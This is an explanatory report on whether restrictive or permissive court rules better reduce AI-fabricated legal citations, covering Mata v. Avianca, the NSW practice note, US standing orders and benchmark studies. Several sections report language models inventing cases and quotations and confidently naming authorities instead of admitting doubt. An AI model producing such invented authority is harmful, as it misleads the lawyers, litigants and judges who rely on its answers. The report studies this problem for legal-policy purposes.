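# Do restrictive or permissive rules on professional AI use better reduce fabricated legal citations?

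## How fabricated citations reach court and what kinds of rules address them

Lawyers in common-law countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and judges rely on those decisions being real. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have used generative AI to draft court documents, some of which cite decisions that no court ever made. Here, a fabricated citation means a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, while misrepresented authority means a real case cited for something it does not say. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of these kinds, in documents filed by both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Some courts have responded with rules about the use of AI, and others with rules about the accuracy of what people file.

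### Mata v. Avianca

In the first case to attract wide attention, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing decisions that supposedly showed a bankruptcy could pause the time limit. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the response, but he was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

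Avianca's lawyers noticed within two weeks. In their reply, they told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. The plaintiff's lawyers sent what they presented as copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had invented six of these. Castel described the legal analysis in one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, as "gibberish". Neither of the plaintiff's lawyers admitted where the cases had come from until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply.

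Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and required them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected to the lawyers signing a document without any inquiry, and objected even more to their conduct afterward. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

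### Why a false citation looks like a true one

A language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. It does not look anything up unless someone connects it to a search tool. A US case citation has a rigid form (two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year), and a model trained on many of them can fill each slot with something likely. The fabricated citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339. That volume of the Federal Reporter is real, but the citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. The docket number belonged to someone else's appeal, and the three judges named were real, though one of them sat on another court.

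Training also favours guessing. Demir summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers mostly score models on how many answers they get right, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. In Demir's own experiment, six generative models had to pick the holding (the point of law decided) for which a passage cited a case. Demir removed the right answer from 1,670 items, so that "none of these" was correct, but the models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of them, depending on the model. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the 86% came from the old GPT-4o-mini, so the range is weak evidence of how the best systems would perform.

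*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, without search, on naming authorities that real US courts had relied on. When they failed, 20 of the 21 named a specific authority more than 94% of the time rather than declining to answer. This is not a fabrication rate, because some of those authorities will have been real cases that the court had not cited. An instruction not to guess helped some models, with Llama 3.1 8B's share of confident wrong answers falling from 100% to 63%. The instruction did not make the remaining citations more accurate.

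The filer has reasons not to suspect a fabrication. Schwartz's firm had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and thought it was "a super search engine". At some point he looked for the full text of *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel did not believe Schwartz's claim that he suspected nothing until May, but the claim is not absurd as an account of the first filing. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty-five years.

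Later filers could point to the marketing claims of legal software vendors. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) documents that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in 2024 and later removed the phrase from the same web page. One lawyer who had relied on that promise was still fined $3,500. Self-represented litigants are at a greater disadvantage, since many do not know that AI can invent cases and few can afford a commercial database.

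### Five kinds of error

The most useful classification comes from Princeton University, where Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types:

- Non-existent citation: no such case exists. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches nothing.
- Case name mismatch: the name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
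- Incorrect pincite: the case is right, but the page given does not contain the cited material. The researchers' constructed example changes "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511".
- Verbatim misquote: the words in quotation marks are not in the case. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" that the decision does not contain.
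- Content misrepresentation: the case is real but does not support the point. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words, a matter on which that opinion has nothing.

Fabricated citations, as the term is used here, include non-existent cases, invented quotations, and mismatches, where no case of the cited name exists at the cited reference. Misstating what a real case says is misrepresented authority. A wrong page number is neither, and people were making that mistake long before AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes non-existent cases and mismatches, but someone must open the opinion to find invented quotations, misrepresented content, or wrong page numbers. A rule that requires filers to confirm only that each case exists would therefore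 miss those three types of error.

### How often models fabricate

Liu and colleagues also tested how often models fabricate citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 of late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so their figures are a lower bound on all citation errors.

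About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). The newer models also produced more citations per document and cited more obscure cases. The median case in GPT-3.5's output was a landmark that other opinions had cited more than 500 times; for GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. A lawyer may recognize a landmark case as real but has to look up an obscure one to confirm that it exists.

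GPT-5.1 is now a year old and was never the strongest model on sale. The newest measurement is from Thailand, where *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions from Thai court decisions to 33 models and checked the statute sections they cited against the statute book. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. The weakest open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) invented 53%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had fabrication rates at or near zero. Some of the small open models never used the tool, so it did not reduce their fabrications.

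These numbers are not directly comparable with Princeton's. Statutes form a finite, numbered list, while case law is far larger and less orderly, so a model may do well on statutes and worse on cases. The best models of late 2026 very probably fabricate fewer case citations than GPT-5.1 did, but nobody seems to have rerun the Princeton prompts on them, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The gap between models may matter more to courts than the best score, because a litigant using a weak free model still faces a risk that has nearly vanished in the best models.

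An answer can cite real authorities and still be wrong. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with web and case-law search on 413 US legal research questions. The best model answered 42.9% of them fully correctly. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every legal criterion and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. The top score on the test's public leaderboard was 55.77% on 5 November (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). Answers commonly failed because they omitted a rule or authority, which checking that the citations exist would not reveal.

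Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested several specialist legal research tools, which search a legal database before answering, with over 200 queries. According to the breakdown in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), Lexis+ AI gave false answers 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The study counted an answer as false if it misstated the law or claimed support that its source did not give, so these are not rates of invented cases. They are also out of date. In May, LLRX called people who cite the range against today's products "foolish and cringe", but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted it in the present tense in June. LLRX is right about the numbers, but the danger remains. Demir mentions a federal case of October 2026 in which a person who had written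 several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Every such percentage depends on the database used, because a checker can only establish that a citation is missing from that database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that researchers checked identical text against two versions of the same national registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured fabrication rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. The Princeton figures are less exposed to this problem than most because the researchers had Westlaw as well as a free archive.

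### The range of rules

Courts can respond to all this in at least six ways, which run roughly from strict to loose.

| Rule | What it requires of the filer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Use no AI in preparing any filing | Restrictive |
| Partial ban | Use no AI for certain documents or tasks, such as witness evidence | Restrictive |
| Disclosure | Tell the court if AI helped to prepare the document | Restrictive |
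| AI-specific certification | If AI was used, sign a statement that a person has checked the output | Restrictive |
| Tool-neutral verification | Confirm that every authority exists and is accurate, however the document came about | Permissive |
| Guidance or silence | Nothing beyond existing duties | Permissive |

In the United States, many of these rules are standing orders, which one judge issues for all cases before that judge. Elsewhere, a whole court tends to issue the rules, as Australian courts do through practice notes. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) surveys the American rules. At the strict end, the chief justice of Texas had announced that his court would discuss a complete ban. Judge Dale Ho in New York asks lawyers to declare their use of generative AI. An order by Judge Alice Benton in Fulton County covers any "use of AI". Taken literally,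 that includes the ranking of search results in Westlaw and Lexis, which has used AI for decades, so a lawyer could breach the order without knowing it.

In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had reviewed everything it produced. Many commenters objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the plan in June 2024. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule that applies whether or not AI was used, requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Demir reports similar proposals from the State Bar of California and from Texas. Illinois has been the most permissive, with a Supreme Court policy that expressly allows AI in court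 proceedings, subject to safeguards.

Here, AI-specific certification counts as restrictive and tool-neutral verification as permissive, a division one can fairly object to. Both kinds of rule require lawyers to check their citations. Neither certification nor disclosure rules stop anyone from using AI, and a lawyer who checks everything anyway needs only an extra minute to sign. Some hybrid rules are also hard to classify. A Texas county court, for example, requires a licensed human lawyer to verify AI output against a traditional, non-AI source, which regulates the checking tool as well as the drafting tool.

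The line depends on what triggers the duty. If a duty arises only when filers use AI, they can evade it by not mentioning the AI, whereas a duty to verify every citation applies whichever tool they use. A duty triggered by AI use also adds a burden, however small, to choosing AI, which supporters of restrictive rules want and opponents dislike. Some readers may prefer to count certification as permissive, and evidence about bans does not automatically apply to it.

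### The duty that was already there

These rules add to existing duties. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long applied to anyone who presents a paper to a federal court, whether a lawyer or an unrepresented party. That person certifies, among other things, that the paper's legal contentions have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The certification also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a citation after learning it is false commits a further breach. Lawyers also owe a separate professional duty of candour. New York's version forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. Lawyers in England, Canada and Australia have a comparable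 duty not to mislead the court.

The old duty has gaps, however. In the federal circuit that includes New York, a judge who raises a Rule 11 violation on their own initiative may punish it only after finding subjective bad faith. If the opponent asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the filer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A careless lawyer who admits the mistake at once may therefore go unpunished under Rule 11. The candour rule covers only statements a lawyer knows to be false, so it does not reach a lawyer fooled by a chatbot. An express duty to verify, like Florida's, could close some of these gaps without mentioning AI.

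Any court that adopts an AI rule is therefore adding to an existing duty. Mata's lawyers broke Rule 11 before any AI rule applied to them. The question to test is which addition, a restrictive rule or a permissive one, would lead the same filers with the same caseload to file fewer fabricated citations.

It is hard to measure how many fabricated citations are filed, because public databases hold only the cases in which a court remarked on the material and a researcher picked it up. As UNC Law Library puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". A court that starts checking harder will record more cases even if people file fewer false citations. It is just as important to compare the same filers, which is difficult because courts differ in how many self-represented litigants they see, and the models those litigants use have been changing while the rules changed. A fair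 test would compare similar courts before and after a new rule, with equal effort at detection, and count false citations per document filed.

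## The case for restricting or disclosing AI use

Judges who favour restrictive rules start from the fact that some lawyers kept citing non-existent cases despite an existing duty not to. Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, is one of the most outspoken of these judges and gave five addresses on the subject in 2025. He describes his court's approach as more cautious than any other in Australia and most others in the world. Bell's *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI* (2025), a speech to the Australian Bar Association that August, sets out his reasons at length.

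### Bell's argument

Bell first argues that warnings have not worked. Australian bar associations and law societies were among the first in the world to publish guidance on AI, some of it in 2023. Yet Bell counted at least 23 more Australian cases in the two years after *Nash v Director of Public Prosecutions (WA)*, the first in the country to expose the problem. He suspected there were many others, because most of these were easy to spot. A Queensland litigant, Ms Wise, relied on four non-existent decisions when she tried to have a tribunal member removed from her case, even though she had been warned about three of them in earlier proceedings. Her case does not clearly support a ban, however, because someone who ignores a direct warning may well ignore a practice note too.

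Bell also argues that fluent text makes the people who should check it less wary. Language models write with "great confidence and clarity of language", as he thinks the best fraudsters do. A colleague had asked GPT-4o how people saw Bell as a judge. It answered "conservative" and quoted an article in the *Australian Financial Review* that did not exist. Bell described GPT-4o as the most recent technology, but it was fifteen months old by then.

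A better example is *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, in which the Supreme Court of Victoria wanted joint written submissions. The defence lawyers used AI and did not check the result, which cited non-existent cases and misquoted a parliamentary speech. The prosecutors signed it anyway, and later explained that "we ultimately agreed with the conclusion". Bell observes that the drafter, the opponent and even the judge are more likely to miss a fabricated citation when it supports a correct statement of law. In the US state of Georgia, fake cases got into a court's judgment.

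If people skip checking because AI-generated text reads well, another instruction to check relies on the same attention that has already lapsed, whereas a ban removes the text. This seems to me the best reason to restrict the tool rather than regulate its output, but Bell supports it only with cases where someone failed to check. Those cases don't show how many other people read equally fluent text and looked up every citation.

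Courts also bear much of the burden. Bell expects it to fall most heavily on tribunals and lower courts, which see the most self-represented litigants and have the least time. He says that having to check everything those litigants file could become "intolerable". His later speech *The year that was* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, that judges were acting as "human filters" for machine-made arguments. This burden is a good reason to make filers check their own work, which a tool-neutral verification duty also does. The burden favours a restrictive rule only if that rule leads to fewer false citations for the court to find.

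Seven months after his practice note took effect, Bell told the barristers that many of his original concerns remained and that "some have increased". He singled out hallucinations (plausible but false output), citing a May 2025 *New York Times* article which reported that newer "reasoning" models made more factual errors than older ones. The Princeton tests later supported his view for ChatGPT's free default models, but the Thai results suggest that it no longer holds for AI in general.

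Another argument often made for bans is that a clear line is easier to follow than a standard of care. Drivers know whether they have broken a speed limit, but can argue about whether they drove reasonably. A lawyer like Steven Schwartz in *Mata* could believe he had done enough to "make a reasonable inquiry", but would have almost no room to misjudge whether he had followed a rule that said "do not use AI". Bell did not make this argument in his speech to the barristers. The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* comes closest among New South Wales sources. It welcomed his practice note as "a clear expression of lawyers' obligations", though whether the note draws a clear line depends on its text.

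Bell also has reasons for caution that have little to do with citations. He worries about confidential documents leaking into public chatbots, copyright, lawyers losing the habit of thinking, and a two-tier system in which only large firms can afford the safer tools. At a December 2024 briefing reported in Neilson's *‘Not a substitute’* (2024), he said he preferred "to err on the conservative side" because of the human element in justice. A restriction could achieve much of what he wants without changing the number of fabricated citations.

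### What Practice Note SC Gen 23 restricts

Bell issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in November 2024 and amended it on 28 January 2025 after lawyers objected to parts of it. It took effect on 3 February. Other courts in the state have adopted it, including the District Court, which did so from the same day, and the Local Court, whose *Practice Note* (2026) applies it from 12 January 2026. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has 26 numbered paragraphs.

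The opening paragraphs define generative AI as technology that creates new content from patterns in training material. They cover public chatbots and products built for lawyers, naming Lexis Advance AI, Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel Core among others. Paragraph 5 accepts that AI can help with drafting and summarising, and describes the note as a guide to when this is acceptable.

Paragraph 6 exempts spelling and grammar correction, transcription, translation and formatting. It exempts search engines that return a list of websites, provided they do not also write what looks like a personalised answer. Google now puts AI-written text above many of its results, so some of a lawyer's Google searches could be exempt and others not. The note also exempts dedicated legal research software that uses AI "to conduct searches" across legislation, judgments and legal writing.

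The exemption for research software is hard to reconcile with the list of products in paragraph 3. Some of those products search a legal database and then write an answer from the results. The exemption appears to cover the search but not the writing, although the user sees only a single answer. The ambiguity matters because tools of this kind also made errors when Magesh and colleagues tested them.

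Paragraphs 7 and 8 list the risks, beginning with hallucinations, and paragraph 9A deals with three kinds of confidential material: documents under suppression or non-publication orders, documents obtained by subpoena, and documents the other side had to hand over. The November version banned entering any of this material into an AI program. Bell had told lawyers he was "open to persuasion", and *AI ban in NSW courtrooms bends to pressure* (Neilson, 2025) describes the compromise he reached. Lawyers may now enter the material if they are satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment, be used only for that case, and not be used to train any model. Paragraph 9B adds a list of permitted uses: chronologies, indexes, witness lists, briefs, summaries of documents and transcripts, and written submissions.

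The actual prohibition, in paragraphs 10 to 15, covers evidence. Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness has said. Bell's reason is that these documents should contain what the witness knows. People may use AI for merely preparatory work, and in exceptional cases the court may permit it in an annexure. Every affidavit must also state that AI did not generate its content, so a witness who hides that it did has to swear to something false. By Lawyers, a publisher of practice guides, records a new court rule, 35.3B, on AI in affidavits.

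Under paragraphs 19 to 25, an expert witness needs the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. The application must name the program and version, and explain the benefit. An expert who gets permission must then disclose which parts of the report involved AI and normally attach a record of the prompts. Bell justifies these rules by saying that courts and opponents need to follow an expert's reasoning to test it.

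In the American case *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation used GPT-4o to draft an expert declaration about deepfakes. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist. In New South Wales he would have needed permission to use AI, and his prompts would probably have been attached to the report. But Bell remarked that, according to his judges, no expert had applied for permission in the requirement's first seven months. He did not explain why. Experts may have stopped using AI for their reports, decided that applying was too much trouble, or used AI without asking.

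Paragraphs 16 to 18 govern written submissions, where lawyers make their legal arguments and cite most of their cases. Authors may use AI, but if they do, they must verify in the body of the document that every citation and reference to authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. They must do the same for references to the evidence. Paragraph 17 forbids them from using only generative AI for this verification, and paragraph 18 preserves all their existing professional duties.

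The duty to verify is broad. Bell sorts the false material that reaches courts into eight types, which overlap with the Princeton list but go further. They include invented passages from explanatory memoranda, and legislation that is fictitious or repealed. In one Canadian case, a tenant's representative relied on Rule 29 of a tribunal's procedural rules, which had only 27 rules. Another type is real authority with no bearing on the dispute. In *May v Costaras*, an appeal about shared property, Bell heard a self-represented litigant read out AI-assisted submissions that digressed into breach of confidence. A filer who honestly followed paragraph 16 would catch almost all of this, including misrepresented authority.

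The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025) records that the January amendments added the word "solely" to paragraph 17. Some lawyers still object to the paragraph, and Bell answers them with two cases. In *JNE24*, an immigration case, a lawyer used Claude to find authorities and Microsoft Copilot to check them, but Copilot failed to catch the fictitious ones. In the other, a Queensland tribunal judge could not find a case called *Crime and Misconduct Commission v Chapman* and tried ChatGPT, which produced facts, issues and supposed locations for a decision that did not exist. Bell is right that one chatbot's opinion is a poor check on another's. His examples are less relevant to a tool that looks up each citation in a law database. Paragraph 17 allows the use of such a tool if a person also does some of the checking.

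SC Gen 23 does not ban the use of AI that produces most fabricated citations, though people often call it a ban. A lawyer in Sydney may ask a public chatbot to write an entire legal argument, including the authorities, and comply with the note by verifying the argument and recording the verification. Bell himself calls the note "deliberately nuanced" and says its rule on witness evidence is the only absolute prohibition. Affidavits set out facts and seldom cite cases. In the terms used here, the note combines a partial ban with an AI-specific certificate. Only the certificate directly addresses most fabricated citations, so the note's record is poor evidence that a full ban would work or that it would fail.

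Readers have not found the note much clearer. All three *Lawyers Weekly* headlines about it in this report use the word "ban" or "restrictive". The latest article, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* (Neilson, 2025), also describes a ban on open-source language models. The note contains no such ban, only the conditions on confidential material. If a specialist legal newspaper can misread the rule, some lawyers and many self-represented litigants probably will too, which weakens the claim that the note draws a clear line.

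### The review of the practice note

Paragraph 26 promises periodic review because the technology is changing quickly. On 17 November 2025, Bell's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) invited the profession to send submissions by 18 December. In February 2026 he told the Law Society that he had received "diverse, thoughtful and some very useful" suggestions. He expected the note to remain "broadly unchanged", with an updated version likely the following month. He said that disclosure and careful verification remained paramount.

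That update does not seem to have appeared. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance current to 9 June, still marks SC Gen 23 as under review. In September, the law firm Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* described the duty to verify citations in the body of submissions as current. The review has so far produced no published assessment of whether the note reduced false citations in its first year.

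### Bans and certificates in American courts

Some American judges have gone further than Bell. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, of the federal court in Chicago, told parties not to use AI to draft their memoranda or as authority to support their motions. This is closer to a real ban on the use that matters, since parties argue the law in their memoranda.

In 2023, days after the *Mata* affair became public, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas ordered everyone appearing before him, with or without a lawyer, to file a certificate at the start of the case. They had to promise either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr accepted that AI had good uses in law but thought legal briefing was not one of them, partly because AI developers, unlike lawyers,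 swear no oath to uphold the law.

A certificate at the start of a case covers documents that nobody has written yet. It may work as an early warning, especially for a self-represented litigant who has never heard of fabricated citations, but that person may have forgotten it by the time they draft a brief months later.

Other federal courts have made rules for a whole district. The District of Hawaii requires anyone who relies on an "unverified source", including AI, to file a declaration disclosing this and confirming that the material is not fictitious. In the District of Nebraska, whoever signs the certificate accompanying a brief must state either that no generative AI program helped draft the brief, or that a human signatory verified all the generated text, including the citations.

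In the Northern District of Texas, Local Rule 7.2(f) now requires parties who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page under a separate heading. The judge may then order the party to identify which parts were prepared with AI. By omitting the heading, a party certifies that no part of the brief was prepared with generative AI.

One complaint from critics of standing orders is that lawyers must learn a different AI rule for each judge. District-wide rules address that complaint, but rules still vary between districts, and an appeal from Hawaii or Nebraska goes to a court with its own rules.

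### What disclosure is supposed to add

Unlike a ban, a disclosure rule lets people use AI while showing opponents and judges which documents involved it. A judge's clerk does not have time to look up every authority in every brief, but can start with the documents labeled as involving AI.

Disclosure could help courts choose which briefs to check for fabricated citations. Suppose a court receives 100 briefs, 20 of them prepared with AI, and 5 of those 20 contain fabricated citations. The clerk has time to check 20 briefs. A random selection would include one of the five on average. If all the AI users disclosed their use, the clerk could check those 20 briefs and find all five.

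Disclosure helps most when few people use AI and the careless ones admit it. Suppose 16 of the 20 AI users disclose their use, and only one of their briefs contains a fabrication. The other four users don't disclose, and all four of their briefs contain one. If the clerk checks the 16 labelled briefs and four others, he or she will find about 1.2 of the five fabrications on average, which is hardly better than chance. Disclosure can also fail when everyone is honest but AI use is common. If 90 of the 100 briefs are labelled and five of those contain fabrications, checking 20 of the 90 will find about 1.1 on average.

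A better argument for compulsory declarations, which does not depend on the clerk's time, is that a false declaration about AI is a separate wrong and often easier to prove. A lawyer fooled by a chatbot may not have breached the duty of candour, but cannot easily deny having used the chatbot. The court can therefore punish the false declaration even when the fabricated citation was an honest mistake, and the requirement may give a nervous lawyer a reason to check before signing.

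A declaration works best when everyone has to make it. If only AI users must declare, a filer who says nothing may have used no AI or may never have read the rule. New South Wales requires every affidavit to state that AI was not used, but does not require this in written submissions. Under the Texas rule, leaving out a disclosure heading certifies that AI played no part, but a self-represented litigant may not realise this. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration only for documents with AI-generated content.

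### Hessert and compelled disclosure

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* challenged a universal declaration of this kind. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces a standing order from the federal court in Colorado, apparently the one at issue. Every filing must contain a certificate about "the use, or non-use, of generative AI", signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting. If AI drafted any of the language, even if somebody later edited it, each signer must certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that all the legal citations refer to real authorities.

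Hessert argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. He also claimed that it violated his rights to due process and equal protection, intruded on work product (material prepared for litigation, which the other side normally cannot see), and amounted to legislating from the bench. On 17 April 2026, Judge Nina Wang rejected all these arguments as "without merit".

The ruling supports the view that courts may compel disclosure, but it carries limited weight. It does not bind judges elsewhere, and Wang was upholding her own court's order and gave no detailed reasons in the passage reproduced on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The reasoning comes from the blog, which compares the certificate with others that courts routinely demand. Parties already have to state their word counts, confirm serving documents on the other side, and disclose who paid for an amicus brief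 (an argument from someone outside the case). Lawyers' free speech in court is also very limited. The blog suggests that requiring the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief might go too far because it would compel a viewpoint, which a statement about AI use does not.

I find this persuasive on free speech, but the post is less helpful on work product, the objection most likely to return in another case. A yes-or-no statement about AI use reveals almost nothing about how a lawyer thinks. Identifying the AI-written parts of a brief reveals more, and producing the prompts would reveal a good deal. Hessert's loss settles little about these more demanding disclosures. A finding that a rule is lawful also doesn't show whether it reduces fabricated citations.

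### The trouble with "drafting"

Several of these rules apply when AI helps to "draft" a document, but they generally don't define the word. Drafting could mean only writing whole paragraphs, or it could include outlining an argument or polishing a sentence. The largest gap is research, because someone can ask a chatbot for helpful cases and then write every word of the brief personally. The chatbot can then be the source of fabricated citations without, on a natural reading, having drafted anything.

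Lawyers do use AI for research, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. The lawyer in *JNE24* described Claude as a "research tool to identify potentially relevant authorities". Both might have argued that a rule about drafting did not cover their use of AI, or at least not the part that went wrong.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does finding cases with AI count? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Coleman | AI used to draft memoranda or as authority | Unclear; a fake case may count as AI used "as authority" |
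| Judge Starr | Language drafted by generative AI | Probably not |
| Nebraska | A program used in drafting | Probably not |
| Hawaii | Reliance on an unverified source | Probably |
| Northern District of Texas | A brief prepared using generative AI | Probably |
| Colorado order in *Hessert* | AI used in preparing the filing | Yes for the declaration, doubtful for the certificate |
| SC Gen 23, paragraph 16 | AI used in preparing written submissions | Yes, unless the tool is exempt research software |

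The Colorado order shows how easily the gap can arise. Its first sentence covers AI used in "preparing" a filing, so a person who only searched for cases with ChatGPT has to declare it. The duty to certify that the citations are real applies when AI is used in "any drafting". Read literally, the order requires that person to disclose using AI but not to confirm that the cases it supplied exist. A judge would probably not accept this as an excuse, and Rule 11 would apply anyway, but a careful lawyer and a confused litigant could both read the order that way.

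Courts can close the gap by replacing "drafting" with "preparation", as New South Wales and the Northern District of Texas have done. The broader word creates the same problem as Judge Benton's order in Fulton County, because legal databases, search engines and word processors all now include generative features. Exempting research software narrows the rule, but also exempts some of the tools that produce false or misleading answers. Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that most rules are unclear at the margins, and that this one is clear enough for somebody who pastes ten cases from a chatbot into a brief. But for a lawyer whose research database wrote a two-sentence summary, the rule is often less clear than the duty to look up the cases.

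## The case for allowing AI and holding filers to accuracy

Supporters of permissive rules would keep the duty to look up cited cases and drop the other rules on AI use. They argue that the wrong is filing a false authority, which misleads a judge just as much if a lawyer garbled the reference as if ChatGPT invented it. A lawyer who drafts with AI and checks every citation, on this view, does the court no harm. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reasoned similarly in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, quotes the judges as holding that lawyers must verify their citations under duties "that apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

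The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, made the argument in more detail when it opposed the Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate. Its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) compares two lawyers. One asks ChatGPT to draft an entire motion to dismiss an employment claim, while the other writes the motion himself and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer without changing its meaning. Most judges would worry only about the first, but the certificate would have required both to disclose that they had used AI. Afraid that the judge would confuse the two, the second lawyer might give up the editing help or falsely deny using AI, knowing that nobody could detect it, and neither choice would remove false citations from briefs.

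The firm also described how AI text can enter a brief without its author's knowledge. One lawyer might copy an answer from Westlaw's AI research tool into an internal memo, and months later a colleague might copy the memo into a brief. The firm would have to track the origin of every sentence in its files to certify honestly that no AI had helped, but the colleague would only have to look up the citations to confirm that they are right. If the court insisted on a certificate, the firm suggested one stating that a person had checked any AI-generated text. All filers could sign this without disclosing whether they had used AI.

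### The 2023 critique of standing orders

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), by Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown, is the best-known academic statement of this position. Grossman is a lawyer who teaches computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Brown is a computer scientist there, and Grimm is a retired federal judge who directs a judicial institute at Duke University. They wrote the paper a few months after *Mata*, when several judges had followed Brantley Starr in issuing orders. They called the impulse behind the orders understandable, "even commendable", but thought the orders did more harm than good.

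Their complaint about scope began with Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia, who required parties to disclose the use of AI "in any way", not only generative AI. They asked whether a lawyer would have to disclose correcting a draft with Grammarly or typing an ordinary question into a legal database. Defining AI has not become easier since. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*, from an Australian state inquiry, adopts an international definition of AI that representatives of the local bar called "too complex and manifold for general use". The commission's narrower definition of generative AI still covers Grammarly.

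Some orders also demanded details that could reveal a lawyer's strategy. Judge Stephen Vaden, of the US Court of International Trade, wanted parties to name the AI program they used and identify the passages it had helped draft. In California, Judges Araceli Martínez-Olguín and Peter Kang advised lawyers to keep their prompts in case they became relevant. Grossman predicted that cautious firms would respond, "Just don't use it," according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*.

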